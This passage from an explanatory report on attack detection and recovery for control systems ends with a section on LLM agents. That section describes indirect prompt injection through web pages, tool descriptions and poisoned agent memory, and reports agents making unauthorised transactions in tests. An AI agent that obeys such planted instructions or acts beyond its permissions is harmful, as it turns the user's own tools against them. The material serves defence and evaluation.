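A monitor that acts on every plausible state also switches when one of those states is dangerous but false. In the tank with two sensors, an attacker who raises one reading to 1.4 metres makes the monitor switch to half power while the water is at one metre. The tank stays safe, but the learned policy cannot run for as long as the attack continues. More trusted channels do not fully solve this. In Al-Eryani's model, the attacker also influences the learned controller and can use it to push the true load out of the trigger set, and switching is then correct.

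The fallback must therefore be able to run the plant for a long time, and it must be strong enough to counter an attack. Al-Eryani also simulated an attacker who falsified nothing and used real phones to add load to one cell. The network stayed safe with up to two extra sessions per period but not with five. The monitor measured the load correctly and switched to the fallback, but the fallback could not reduce the load fast enough.

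### Simplex for learned perception

A monitor can also check a learned perception system if it has another way to detect what the system misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a learned driving system with a conventional detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this guarantee determines the speed at which the car can always stop in time.

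In a driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss a parked obstacle in the car's lane. Without the obstacle detector, the car crashed in all ten runs. With it, the car braked every time and never crashed, but never finished the route. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the detector often stopped the car unnecessarily, and only one run in ten finished. The researchers then let the safety layer use the learned system's lane boundaries to judge whether an obstacle was in the way, and seven runs in ten finished. In a separate simulator, they passed the detected obstacle's position to a route planner so that the car could steer around the obstacle, and 29 of 39 runs finished.

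Using a learned output in the safety layer is unusual, and the argument for it is weaker against an attacker than against ordinary faults. The proof requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, so neither can use the other's output. But both use the same sensors, which Bansal and colleagues assume are working correctly. An attacker who alters the camera image might hide an obstacle and shift the lane boundary at the same time, and the safety layer could then treat an obstacle ahead as one in the next lane. They also show that if both functions fail, using the lane boundaries can make the car less safe than using the obstacle detector alone.

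### Commands that are safe but wrong

A monitor protects only what its designers include in the safe set. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and arrive before its fuel ran out. They gave it faulty high-level commands that did not cause a collision, such as a command to skip a checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

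When the mission's rules were added to a monitor that checked only the current state, it detected faults in 41 per cent of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44 per cent because by then the car could often no longer finish the mission. A monitor that predicted how each command would affect both driving safety and the mission raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31 to 15 per cent. Tsai and Hariri ran each monitor 108 times. Their tests used faulty commands with true sensor readings, so they did not cover an attacker who also falsifies the car's position, which could make a forbidden route look permitted.

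## Responding after an alarm

When an alarm sounds on the tank, the depth reading may be false and the pump is still running. The usual response is to stop using the suspect channel, estimate the depth without it, bring the water back to a safe level, and then decide whether to resume normal control or stop. Researchers have studied these steps much less than detection. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found only 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023.

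### Finding the false sensor

An alarm may show that an estimate is wrong without showing which sensor caused the error, because estimates often combine readings from several sensors. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a system that tries to identify the false sensor on drones and ground rovers. After an alarm, it checks how much each part of the estimated state, such as position or heading, has jumped over the last four steps. If the jumps stay outside their normal range, DeLorean stops using the sensor behind that part of the state. In simulated missions, it identified the false sensors 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 to 63 per cent for three methods that only compare residuals with a threshold.

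In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) instead continually update the probability that each sensor is false. If that probability is close to 50%, the controller can test the sensor by choosing a command that would lead to different readings depending on whether the sensor is false. The command must be safe in both cases. This works only if a command's effect depends on the plant's state. In the tank, full power adds 20 centimetres a minute at any depth, so no pump command would help.

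They tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. Among the methods they compared it with, one ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on the model alone, and three gave suspicious readings less weight. In the longer attacks, all four let the pole fall in every run because their predictions drifted. The new method failed much less often because it kept using the sensors it still classed as reliable.

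### Rolling forward from a checkpoint

The controller can replace a false reading by calculating forward from an older, trusted estimate of the plant's state. In *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), the system regularly saves a correct state estimate, called a checkpoint, in secure storage, and also saves the commands that follow. After an alarm, it applies the plant's equations to the checkpoint, one saved command at a time, until it reaches the present.

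Suppose the tank's last trusted depth was one metre, three minutes ago, and the saved commands since then set the pump to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent of full power. The equations give depths of 1.02, 1.06 and 1.11 metres, so the estimated depth is now about 1.11 metres, whatever the sensor reports. This estimate is wrong if the pump did not carry out the commands.

The checkpoint must be older than the attack, which may have started well before the alarm. Dash and colleagues found that their system detected steady false data within 3.3 seconds when it affected all of a vehicle's sensors, but took up to 15 to 18 seconds when it affected only the satellite position. DeLorean therefore records states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. When an alarm sounds, it discards the current window and uses the previous one.

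The end of the saved window can still be false if an attack starts late in one window and triggers the alarm in the next, as happened in one of their tests. Only states older than the longest possible undetected attack are certain to be clean.

But an older checkpoint gives errors more time to build up. How much this matters depends on the plant. In the tank, an error of 5 centimetres in the saved depth shrinks to less than 2 after ten minutes, because the water tends towards the same level wherever it starts. On a drone, an error of 0.2 metres a second in the saved speed produces a position error of 3 metres after 15 seconds.

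DeLorean limits this problem by rolling forward only the parts of the state that depend on sensors giving false readings and using live readings for the rest. The table shows the percentage of simulated missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination without a crash or stall. PID-Piper, an earlier method from the same group, uses a learned controller.

| Types of sensor falsified | PID-Piper | Ignore all sensors | DeLorean |
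|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 (all) | 0 | 82 | 82 |

Ignoring all sensors worked far better here than on the balancing pole, probably because a pole falls over quickly when the estimate is slightly wrong. Still, during one take-off with false readings from two sensors, a real drone using this method climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, and it later landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path and landed it in the right place.

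### Getting back in time

Once the controller has an estimate, it can plan a route back. Lu and colleagues describe methods that solve this problem:

minimise J, subject to x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k], every x[k] in the safe set, and x[T] in the target set

Here x[0] is the rolled-forward estimate, J is the cost of the manoeuvre, and T is the step by which the plant must have recovered. The plan is useful only if it starts while the plant can still avoid an unsafe state.

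When the tank's reading is frozen and its pump runs at full power, as in the earlier comparison with Stuxnet, the water overflows in the seventh minute. If the pump takes a minute to respond, the operator has to send a new command by the end of the fifth minute. A detector that takes three minutes to raise an alarm therefore leaves two minutes for everything else that has to happen before the command is sent.

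One of the DeLorean tests shows how detection uses up this time on a drone. Ten seconds into a simulated flight, the researchers began adding a slowly growing error to the sensor readings. The alarm came at 25 seconds, when the drone was 3.28 metres off its path, and DeLorean recovered it. The researchers didn't calculate a deadline, but suppose a wall had stood 5 metres from the path in the direction of the drift. At its average drift speed up to the alarm, the drone would have hit the wall about 23 seconds after the attack began. Detection took 15 of those seconds, which would have left 8 for recovery, or probably fewer because the error was growing.

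Engineers can also calculate how long a plant is certain to stay within its stable region whatever the attacker does. Lu and colleagues describe a method that uses these intervals to restart compromised software one component at a time.

### Learned recovery

Some recovery methods use neural networks to predict what a sensor giving false readings should have reported. Others train a policy to steer the plant back. One such method gives the policy a very large reward for reaching the target region, so it learns to get there as soon as possible. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on adaptive cruise control, divides methods for reconstructing a vehicle's path into sequence models, generative models and imitation learning.

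*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trained a recovery policy to respect a vehicle's operating limits, such as its minimum height and distance from obstacles. Under attacks with large errors, the policy completed 92 per cent of simulated missions, compared with 37.5 to 46 per cent for five earlier methods. Under attacks designed to avoid detection, it completed 90 per cent, compared with 17 to 43 per cent.

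DeLorean, one of the five, completed at most 46 per cent of missions, although in its own tests it had completed every mission with one false sensor. Those tests had no obstacles and allowed a final error of 10 metres. The later tests included city streets and allowed only 5 metres, and 81 per cent of DeLorean's failures in them were collisions. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

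SpecGuard's advantage seems to come more from its reward than from its use of a learned controller. PID-Piper also uses a learned controller, but it recovered only about 40 per cent of missions under the stealthy attacks. When the researchers based SpecGuard's reward only on whether the policy kept or broke each limit, the policy broke limits in about a quarter of attack-free missions. It broke none when the reward also reflected how close the vehicle was to each limit.

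The SpecGuard study compared a policy that always flies the vehicle with one that takes over only after an alarm. The policy that waits for an alarm needed about 5 hours of training instead of 20, recovered three times faster and broke slightly fewer limits under attack. In all these attacks, the researchers used software to falsify the readings of one type of sensor at a time. On real vehicles, SpecGuard recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20.

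### When the actuator is compromised

An attacker who adds 30 per cent of full power to every pump command raises the water to 1.2 metres under the ordinary pump rule. If the monitor switches to the half-power fallback, the pump runs at 80 per cent and the water rises towards 1.6 metres, so the tank overflows. The fallback is safe against false readings but handles false commands worse than the controller it replaced.

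A fallback often needs more authority, meaning ability to move the plant, than the normal controller. It starts after the attack has pushed the plant away from its target, and the attack may still be going on. A controller can counter an added 0.3 by lowering its command, but countering an added 0.6 would require a command below zero. Even with the command at zero, the water settles at 1.2 metres, and lowering the level further would take something else, such as a drain valve.

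If the plant has spare actuators, the controller can shift work to the healthy ones. Suppose v is the total effect the controller wants, actuator 1 is healthy and actuator 2 is compromised. The controller then chooses u₁ so that

b₁u₁ + b₂ũ₂ = v

where b₁ and b₂ describe how strongly each actuator affects the plant, and ũ₂ is what the compromised one is actually doing. For example, two smaller pumps might each be able to hold the tank at one metre by running at full power. If an attacker switches one off, the other can take over, but it has no power left to make up for a leak. If the attacker runs one at full power, the operator can switch the other off but cannot bring the water below one metre.

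Another approach is to adjust the command to cancel the attack. Nematollahi, Khorasani and Meskin (2026), in *Resilient Output Containment under Undisclosed Leader Dynamics and Actuator Attacks*, do this with an adaptive layer between the controller and the actuator, which they tested on simulated drones carrying suspended loads. Their proof requires that the attack never cancels or reverses the defender's command. With a single actuator, for example, the proof covers an attack that halves the command but not one that reduces it to zero.

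*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate the false part of the command and subtract it. The network starts estimating only after an attack is detected, which can be too late, as in the zero-dynamics attack that emptied a laboratory tank before the alarm.

Designers can check for some of these problems in advance. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) considers plants that move between distinct states. It requires a route from every state where the operator might detect an attack to a region where the attacker can no longer interfere, and the route must not pass through a vulnerable state.

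### Reducing the damage before the alarm

An engineer can also rewrite the controller so that false readings do less harm before anyone notices them. Suppose the tank has two level sensors and the pump rule uses only the first. A rule that uses the average of the two readings gives the same commands when both are correct. If an attacker lowers the first reading by 30 centimetres, the average falls by only 15.

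In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to sensors that measure different things, using the plant's equations to relate them. They consider the versions of a linear controller that behave identically when there is no noise or attack, and look for the one with the smallest bound on the states a stealthy attacker can reach.

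They tested this on a simulated plant with four connected tanks. The measure of the bound's size fell by 11 per cent when the attacker controlled the sensor in tank 1, and by 16 per cent with all four sensors under attack. The measure adds up squared distances, so the typical distance fell by only about 6 to 8 per cent. Under the new version, a simulated attack on the sensor in tank 1 disturbed tanks 1 and 4 less but tanks 2 and 3 slightly more. The method assumes that commands reach the actuators unaltered, and its mathematics does not cover neural-network policies.

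### False alarms and provoked responses

An operator who stopped the tank at every alarm from the three-sigma test would make about four unnecessary stops a day.

Dash and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms on DeLorean and on methods based on residuals by flying a simulated drone in wind with no attack. The methods based on residuals started an unnecessary recovery in three or four of 20 missions, which made missions over 10 per cent longer on average. DeLorean's separate diagnosis rejected most of the false alarms, so DeLorean started one unnecessary recovery in 20 missions, and the average delay was about 1 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain with so few missions, but a second check that works differently from the detector is a sensible way to avoid needless responses.

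An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) cites Iran's claim that it used a cyber-attack to make an American RQ-170 surveillance drone land on its territory. If a drone lands whenever it detects spoofing, an attacker who wants to capture it only has to make the spoofing obvious. Lu and colleagues describe one study that tries to infer where the attacker is steering a vehicle, so that the response can avoid that place.

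### Resuming or stopping

DeLorean returns to normal control when its detector stops reporting an attack, but the attacker may only have paused. A system can also make the opposite mistake and keep rejecting a sensor that has become accurate again. In one of Andersson and Dán's tests, the attack on the wheel sensor ended a second before the attack on the motion sensor. Without test commands, their method still treated the wheel sensor as unreliable during that second. With them, it began treating the sensor as reliable again sooner. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues list when to resume and when to call a human among the unsolved problems.

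Stopping is reasonable for the tank if the operator can cut the pump's power, since the water then drains away. A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash, so Lu and colleagues set its target as standing still on the shoulder. They also describe a powered leg brace that has to keep its wearer stepping forward after a push, because freezing mid-stride could make the person fall.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it has to stay under control without the false channel until it reaches somewhere safe to land. A drone can land almost anywhere, but the ground below may be crowded or controlled by the attacker. Existing recovery methods need a list of safe destinations before take-off, and a place on the list may no longer be safe when the drone needs it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having a language model with access to the drone's camera choose a landing place during the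 flight, such as an empty roof instead of a crowded one. They also plan a separate program to check the model's choice, because it might be unsafe or out of reach. They have not yet tested the system.

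## Testing the protected controller

A detector can catch every attack in a test and still let a careful attacker damage the plant. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed this in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), using SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized working treatment plant in Singapore. One of its six stages keeps the water near pH 7 by switching an acid pump on above 7.05 and off below 6.95. Water below pH 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes.

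The researchers first reported a false high pH to the controller, so the acid pump kept running. In a second attack, the pump ignored commands to switch off. They also tried several random attacks, and a cumulative-sum test on the residual detected every attack. The researchers then assumed an adaptive attacker, who kept every false reading just within the detector's limit. Even when the detector used a more detailed linear model, this attacker brought the pH below 5 in a four-minute attack without triggering an alarm.

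### Damage plotted against false alarms

Every detector has a detection rate of zero against an attacker who never triggers the alarm, so that rate cannot show which detector is better. Urbina and colleagues instead measure, at each alarm threshold, the largest deviation an unnoticed attacker can cause per unit of time (such as how fast the pH can fall) and the average time between false alarms. Plotting the first against the second gives a curve for each detector. For the same average time between false alarms, the detector with the lower curve is better.

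To measure false alarms, the engineer runs the plant without an attack and divides the running time by the number of alarms. This gives the average time between false alarms, which is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate because a rate of 0.1 per cent means one false alarm every 17 minutes if the detector checks once a second, but one every 17 hours if it checks once a minute.

To measure the deviation, the engineer works out the most harmful reading the attacker can send at each step without an alarm. If ŷ[k] is the reading the detector predicts, τ the threshold, b the allowance and S[k] the running total, the false readings are

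ỹ[k] = ŷ[k] ± τ for a test of single samples

ỹ[k] = ŷ[k] ± (τ + b − S[k]) for a cumulative sum

If we ignore noise, an attacker can cause one residual of 11 centimetres in the tank without triggering the cumulative sum alarm. This brings the running total up to the threshold, and the attacker can then cause a residual of 1 centimetre each minute. With the three-sigma alarm, the attacker can cause a residual of 6 centimetres every minute.

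This measure can reverse a ranking based on detection rate. Suppose a test collection for the tank contains only attacks that shift a single reading by 8 centimetres:

| | Three-sigma alarm | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these attacks detected | 84 per cent | About 20 per cent |
| Average time between false alarms | 6.2 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Largest unnoticed rise in the true depth | Almost 20 cm | Under 6 cm |

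The three-sigma alarm detects far more of the collection, but the cumulative sum protects the tank better and gives fewer false alarms.

The step-by-step attack is not always the worst one. Against the cumulative sum, it raises the water by 3.4 centimetres. An attacker can raise it by 5.6 centimetres by starting with the small errors and adding the large one only after the small ones have taken full effect.

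Urbina and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test on one of SWaT's tanks. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so a reading 0.3 metres too low is enough to cause an overflow. The single-sample test prevented this only with thresholds low enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal running.

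The two quantities also need different kinds of evidence. Data from a real plant give the most reliable false-alarm times, but researchers cannot attack the plant. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are less realistic. A testbed such as SWaT is in between, because researchers can attack it but must avoid attacks that would wreck its pumps.

### What the public datasets contain

Most researchers test detectors on recorded data instead of a running plant. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed intrusion detectors for industrial systems. The table shows some of the public datasets those papers used.

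| Dataset | Plant | Contents | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris-Gas | Miniature gas pipeline | 214,580 network messages, 60,048 of them from 35 kinds of attack | 11.8% |
| SWaT | Water treatment | Readings from over 50 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days, with 36 attacks in the last four | 9.0% |
| BATADAL | Water | Process readings | 1.6% |
| HAI | Several processes | Process readings | 1.1% |
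| WADI | Water distribution | Readings from 127 sensors | 1.0% |

In SWaT, the attackers sat between the stage controllers and the supervisory computer and interfered with the process, for example by shutting down a pump. They carried out each attack only once, and some lasted for hours.

Papers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack samples the detector flagged:

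F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Long attacks dominate this score. One attack accounts for 63 per cent of SWaT's attack samples, and a detector that missed it had very low recall even though it caught most of the other attacks. Accuracy, the share of samples classified correctly, is even less informative. Attacks make up 12 per cent of the SWaT test data, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 88 per cent accurate.

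The choice of sensors also affects the score, and some papers on WADI use a subset without explaining why. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a simple linear method that scored 0.50 on WADI with all 127 sensors and 0.66 with a common subset of 112. On SWaT it scored 0.83, higher than all seven published detectors they compared it with. They also call the SWaT recordings a flawed and unreliable benchmark and want researchers to stop using them as one.

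An F1 score computed from a recording also does not measure damage. The recorded attackers did not adapt to the detector under test, and a recorded plant cannot respond to a new controller's commands.

### Point adjustment

Many published F1 scores also depend on point adjustment, in which researchers count every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags even one of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this on the grounds that plant operators care whether an alarm sounded, not how many samples were above the threshold.

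The adjustment reasonably reflects what operators want, but it also gives high scores to random guessing. Suppose every attack lasts an hour, the plant takes a reading each second, and a detector flags one sample in a thousand at random. The detector has a 97 per cent chance of flagging at least one sample in each attack. If attacks make up 12 per cent of the data, the adjustment raises its F1 score from 0.002 to 0.98.

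Real datasets show the same effect. Sarfraz and colleagues give these F1 scores:

| Dataset | Random guessing, unadjusted | Random guessing, adjusted | Best published detector, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.218 | 0.963 | 0.941 |
| WADI, 127 sensors | 0.101 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| WADI, 112 sensors | 0.101 | 0.907 | 0.833 |

In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a random detector got an adjusted score of 0.96 on WADI while flagging only 0.17 per cent of the samples. A high adjusted score is therefore no evidence that a detector works. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Kim, Choi and colleagues found that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without the adjustment, so removing the adjustment does not make a weak benchmark informative.

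One stricter version gives credit only if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another, which gives credit only if the detector raises the alarm within a set number of steps. The second is closer to what a controller needs, provided the limit is based on how much time is left to save the plant.

Newer scores can still mislead if researchers try several times and report the best result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, measured how often random guessing reached at least 90 per cent of the best real detector's score on 250 general-purpose recordings:

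| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an attack | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the curve of precision against recall | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Lyu recommends scores based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report how many attempts they made. None of the recordings came from SWaT or WADI, but Lamberts and colleagues found a similar weakness on SWaT. Random alarms had a higher affiliation F1 there than two published detectors.

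### How to run the test

The tester should set the attack budget before seeing any results, because it is easy to settle afterwards on one the defence happens to withstand. The budget should specify which channels are attacked, the size of each change, what the attacker knows and how long the attack lasts. Duration mattered in the pH test because an attacker with enough time could get below pH 5 whichever model the detector used. With the best model, this would have taken over five minutes.

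The attacker should then adapt to the defence, and the search for the worst attack should start from several points. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* repeated each search from five random starts and kept the policy's lowest success rate, because a single search can miss the worst case.

A defence trained against one attacker may also fail against another. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained a policy to defend a simulated computer network, where the best possible score was zero. The policy scored −19 against the attacker it had trained with, which headed straight for the most important server, and −104 against one that took over the rest of the network on the way.

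Tests should cover the controller as well as the detector, because both affect how much damage an attack does. Urbina and colleagues simulated false actuator commands in a power grid that should run at 60 hertz. With a controller that reacted only to the current error, like the tank's pump rule, an undetected attacker could keep the frequency too high. A controller that also reacted to the accumulated error returned the frequency to 60 hertz, although it could still swing widely for a short time. Even a brief deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators, so the tester should record both the peak and the final deviation. Anyone who retrains a learned controller has to repeat the test, even if the detector stays the same.

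Whether the attacker or defender acts first within the loop also matters. In McFadden and colleagues' simulation, a defender trained to act before the attacker scored −17 when it did so and −73 when the attacker acted first.

The same loop should also run without an attack, to show how much the defence reduces performance and what happens after a false alarm. Urbina and colleagues propose measuring how an unnecessary response affects the plant, since a response that is safe during an attack may be dangerous when there is none.

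Finally, the developers should train the policy several times from different random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting weights and other chance events in training. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs and preferably 20 or more. In the path-finding study, three runs had almost the same average success rate under attack, between 94.6 and 95.1 per cent, but their success rates in the worst attack setting ranged from 72.5 to 84.2 per cent. A single run could therefore have misled the developers about the worst case.

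### How often researchers do this

Few published evaluations come close to this standard. In Lamberts and colleagues' review of papers up to 2021, the average paper used 1.3 datasets and compared its new detector with 0.5 earlier ones. Only 16 papers used the newer scores that account for time, and 157 gave no numerical measure. Urbina and colleagues found no earlier work on physics-based detection that had used simulations, a testbed and real data together.

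McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security tasks. Of these, 58 per cent did not mention repeated training runs, and another 9 per cent only partly addressed variation between runs. About 35 per cent did not allow for conditions that change over time, most often because they assumed an attacker who never changes strategy. Only four papers were about the security of physical systems, so these figures are an indirect guide to how researchers test learned plant controllers.

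### A reviewer's checklist

A safety reviewer should ask to see:

1. The attack budget, with evidence that the testers fixed it before the first run.
2. The curve of largest unnoticed deviation against time between false alarms, with the chosen threshold marked and the number of false alarms behind each estimate.
3. How the testers adapted the attack to this defence, how many searches they ran, and the worst result.
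4. Recordings of the plant's true state with the controller, detector, monitor and fallback all running together.
5. The same recordings without an attack, including some in which a false alarm triggers the response.
6. Results from every training run, including the worst.
7. For any score from a public dataset, the unadjusted score, the scores of random guessing and a simple method, and a list of the attacks the detector missed.
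8. Which results came from a real plant, which from a testbed and which from a simulation.

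## How the channels of an AI agent differ from sensors and actuators

An AI agent also runs in a loop. It reads an input, a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the agent reads the result. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of earlier steps, makes plans and can communicate with other agents. The loop is similar enough to a feedback controller's to compare the two part by part, but many of the defences described so far depend on properties that text and tool calls lack.

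### An agent that orders paper

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to keep at least 20 boxes of printer paper in stock. Once a day, the agent reads a stock spreadsheet, a supplier's web page and its own notes on earlier orders. It can place an order or send an email.

| Control loop | AI agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The files, accounts and services the agent can affect | The paper store and the company's account with the supplier |
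| State | What one must know about them to predict what happens next | Boxes in stock and on order |
| Sensor channel | A web page, file, email, saved note or tool result | The spreadsheet and the supplier's page |
| Target | The user's request | At least 20 boxes |
| Policy | The language model and its standing instructions | The model decides whether to order |
| Command channel and actuator | A tool call and the tool that carries it out | The order and the ordering software |

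The points where an attacker can interfere with an AI agent's loop also correspond to those in a learned controller's loop. An attacker could hide boxes before the stock count, edit the spreadsheet, change an order on its way to the supplier, or tamper with the ordering software.

Part of this loop follows an equation, in which tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus what the office uses. If the office uses about two boxes a day and the spreadsheet drops from 30 boxes to 4 overnight, a residual test would flag the change.

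### No equation for the next web page

No such equation describes the supplier's page. Its prices, descriptions and reviews change for reasons the agent cannot observe, and the agent reads the page to learn about those changes.

A language model can calculate how probable a piece of text is, which gives a kind of residual. But an accurate page with unexpected news, such as a product recall, may be very improbable, while an attacker can state a false price in ordinary words. The chi-squared test works because engineers know how large the residual should be when there is no attack, but nobody has a comparable noise model for the web.

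### A small change has no natural size

In the tank, an error of 5 centimetres usually does less harm than one of 30. Text has no comparable measure of an error's size. Changing an order quantity from 10 to 100 adds only one character, while rewriting an entire product page can leave its meaning unchanged.

This matters because the penalties and certificates for neural-network policies assume a limit on how much an observation can change. A designer could limit the number of altered characters, but this would allow the extra zero and exclude the harmless rewrite. An attacker who owns a web page can also write all of it, so a limit on edits does not describe what that attacker can do.

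Counting false channels makes more sense, although an agent's channels are harder to separate than a plant's. One page may contain text from the supplier, an advertiser and an anonymous reviewer. The agent also copies material between channels when it saves notes. Chu describes how a malicious document found in a web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. An investigator who checks only what the agent read on the day of the damage would therefore miss the source of the attack. In the MINJA experiment (2025), which Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries to an agent planted false memories 98.2 per cent of the time.

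### Text that acts as an instruction

The controller always treats the number from the tank's sensor as a depth, so a false reading can change the pump setting but not the target of one metre. In an AI agent, the user's request and the material the agent reads both reach the model as text. The model has to work out which parts are instructions to follow and which are only information, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

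Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as embedding malicious instructions in external content, such as a web page, email or tool result, that later enters the model's input. The survey distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction, such as one to place an ordinary order with a different supplier, need not break any of those rules.

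The attacker needs no access to the agent itself, only control over something the agent may read. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) points out that in some cases the user doesn't have to type anything either. In control terms, an attacker who falsifies one sensor channel may be able to change the target and trigger any command the agent is allowed to send. The possible damage therefore depends heavily on the agent's tools. If the paper-ordering agent could only read the spreadsheet and display a recommendation, an injected instruction could do little more than produce a bad recommendation.

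### Actions that cannot be undone

After a brief false reading, the pump rule brings the water back to one metre. But an agent's actions are usually separate events, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and its next action may not be able to undo them.

Physical plants can also do irreversible damage, as in the Maroochy sewage spill. But the water in the tank has to rise past 1.3 and 1.4 metres before it overflows at 1.5, which gives a monitor time to act, whereas an agent can do all the damage with a single tool call.

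Several actions that are each permitted can also combine to cause harm. Chu treats this as one of the main differences between agents and language models that only produce text. For example, the paper-ordering agent might have permission to read a confidential price agreement and to email suppliers, but the manager would not want it to email the agreement to a rival supplier.

Agents sometimes take unwanted actions even without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8 per cent, and fell to 4.3 per cent when it had rules on when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI made the tasks difficult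 on purpose, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

### False facts, hidden instructions and unfaithful tools

Suppose the spreadsheet lists 4 boxes of paper when there are 40. The agent orders more, and the office runs out of shelf space. The agent has followed the manager's request correctly but relied on a false fact. This is close to ordinary false data injection, and counting the boxes would reveal the error.

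Now suppose every figure is correct, but the supplier's page contains an invisible instruction for AI readers to write in rhyme. The agent orders the right amount of paper and sends the manager a poem about it. Fact-checking would not reveal this problem, because the instruction contains no claim about paper, prices or stock.

A tool can also do something other than what the agent asked. If the agent orders white paper and the ordering software requests yellow, the agent's information and decision were both correct. If the software then reports an order for white paper, the agent cannot discover the mistake from that report, though the manager would find out when the yellow paper arrived. In a covert attack on a plant, the attacker needs access to both the command and sensor channels, but here a single tool provides both channels.

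The boundary between a false fact and an instruction is not always clear. If the supplier's page falsely states that customers must order in multiples of 50, that is a claim about the supplier's rules, but it also changes what the agent orders. A filter that looks only for commands addressed to AI systems could miss it.

Tools can also contain hidden instructions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool comes with a written description for the model to read. Chu describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in these descriptions to make an agent leak data. An agent may therefore read the attack before it uses the tool.

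### How common hidden instructions are

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Google's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and checked the results by hand. They needed to filter the passages because a simple search mostly found text from research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

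Many of the real examples were harmless. Some authors hid jokes, including an instruction for AI assistants to change their tone, and others wanted assistants to add useful context to summaries. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one directed them to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands meant to damage the user's computer, for example by deleting all its files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

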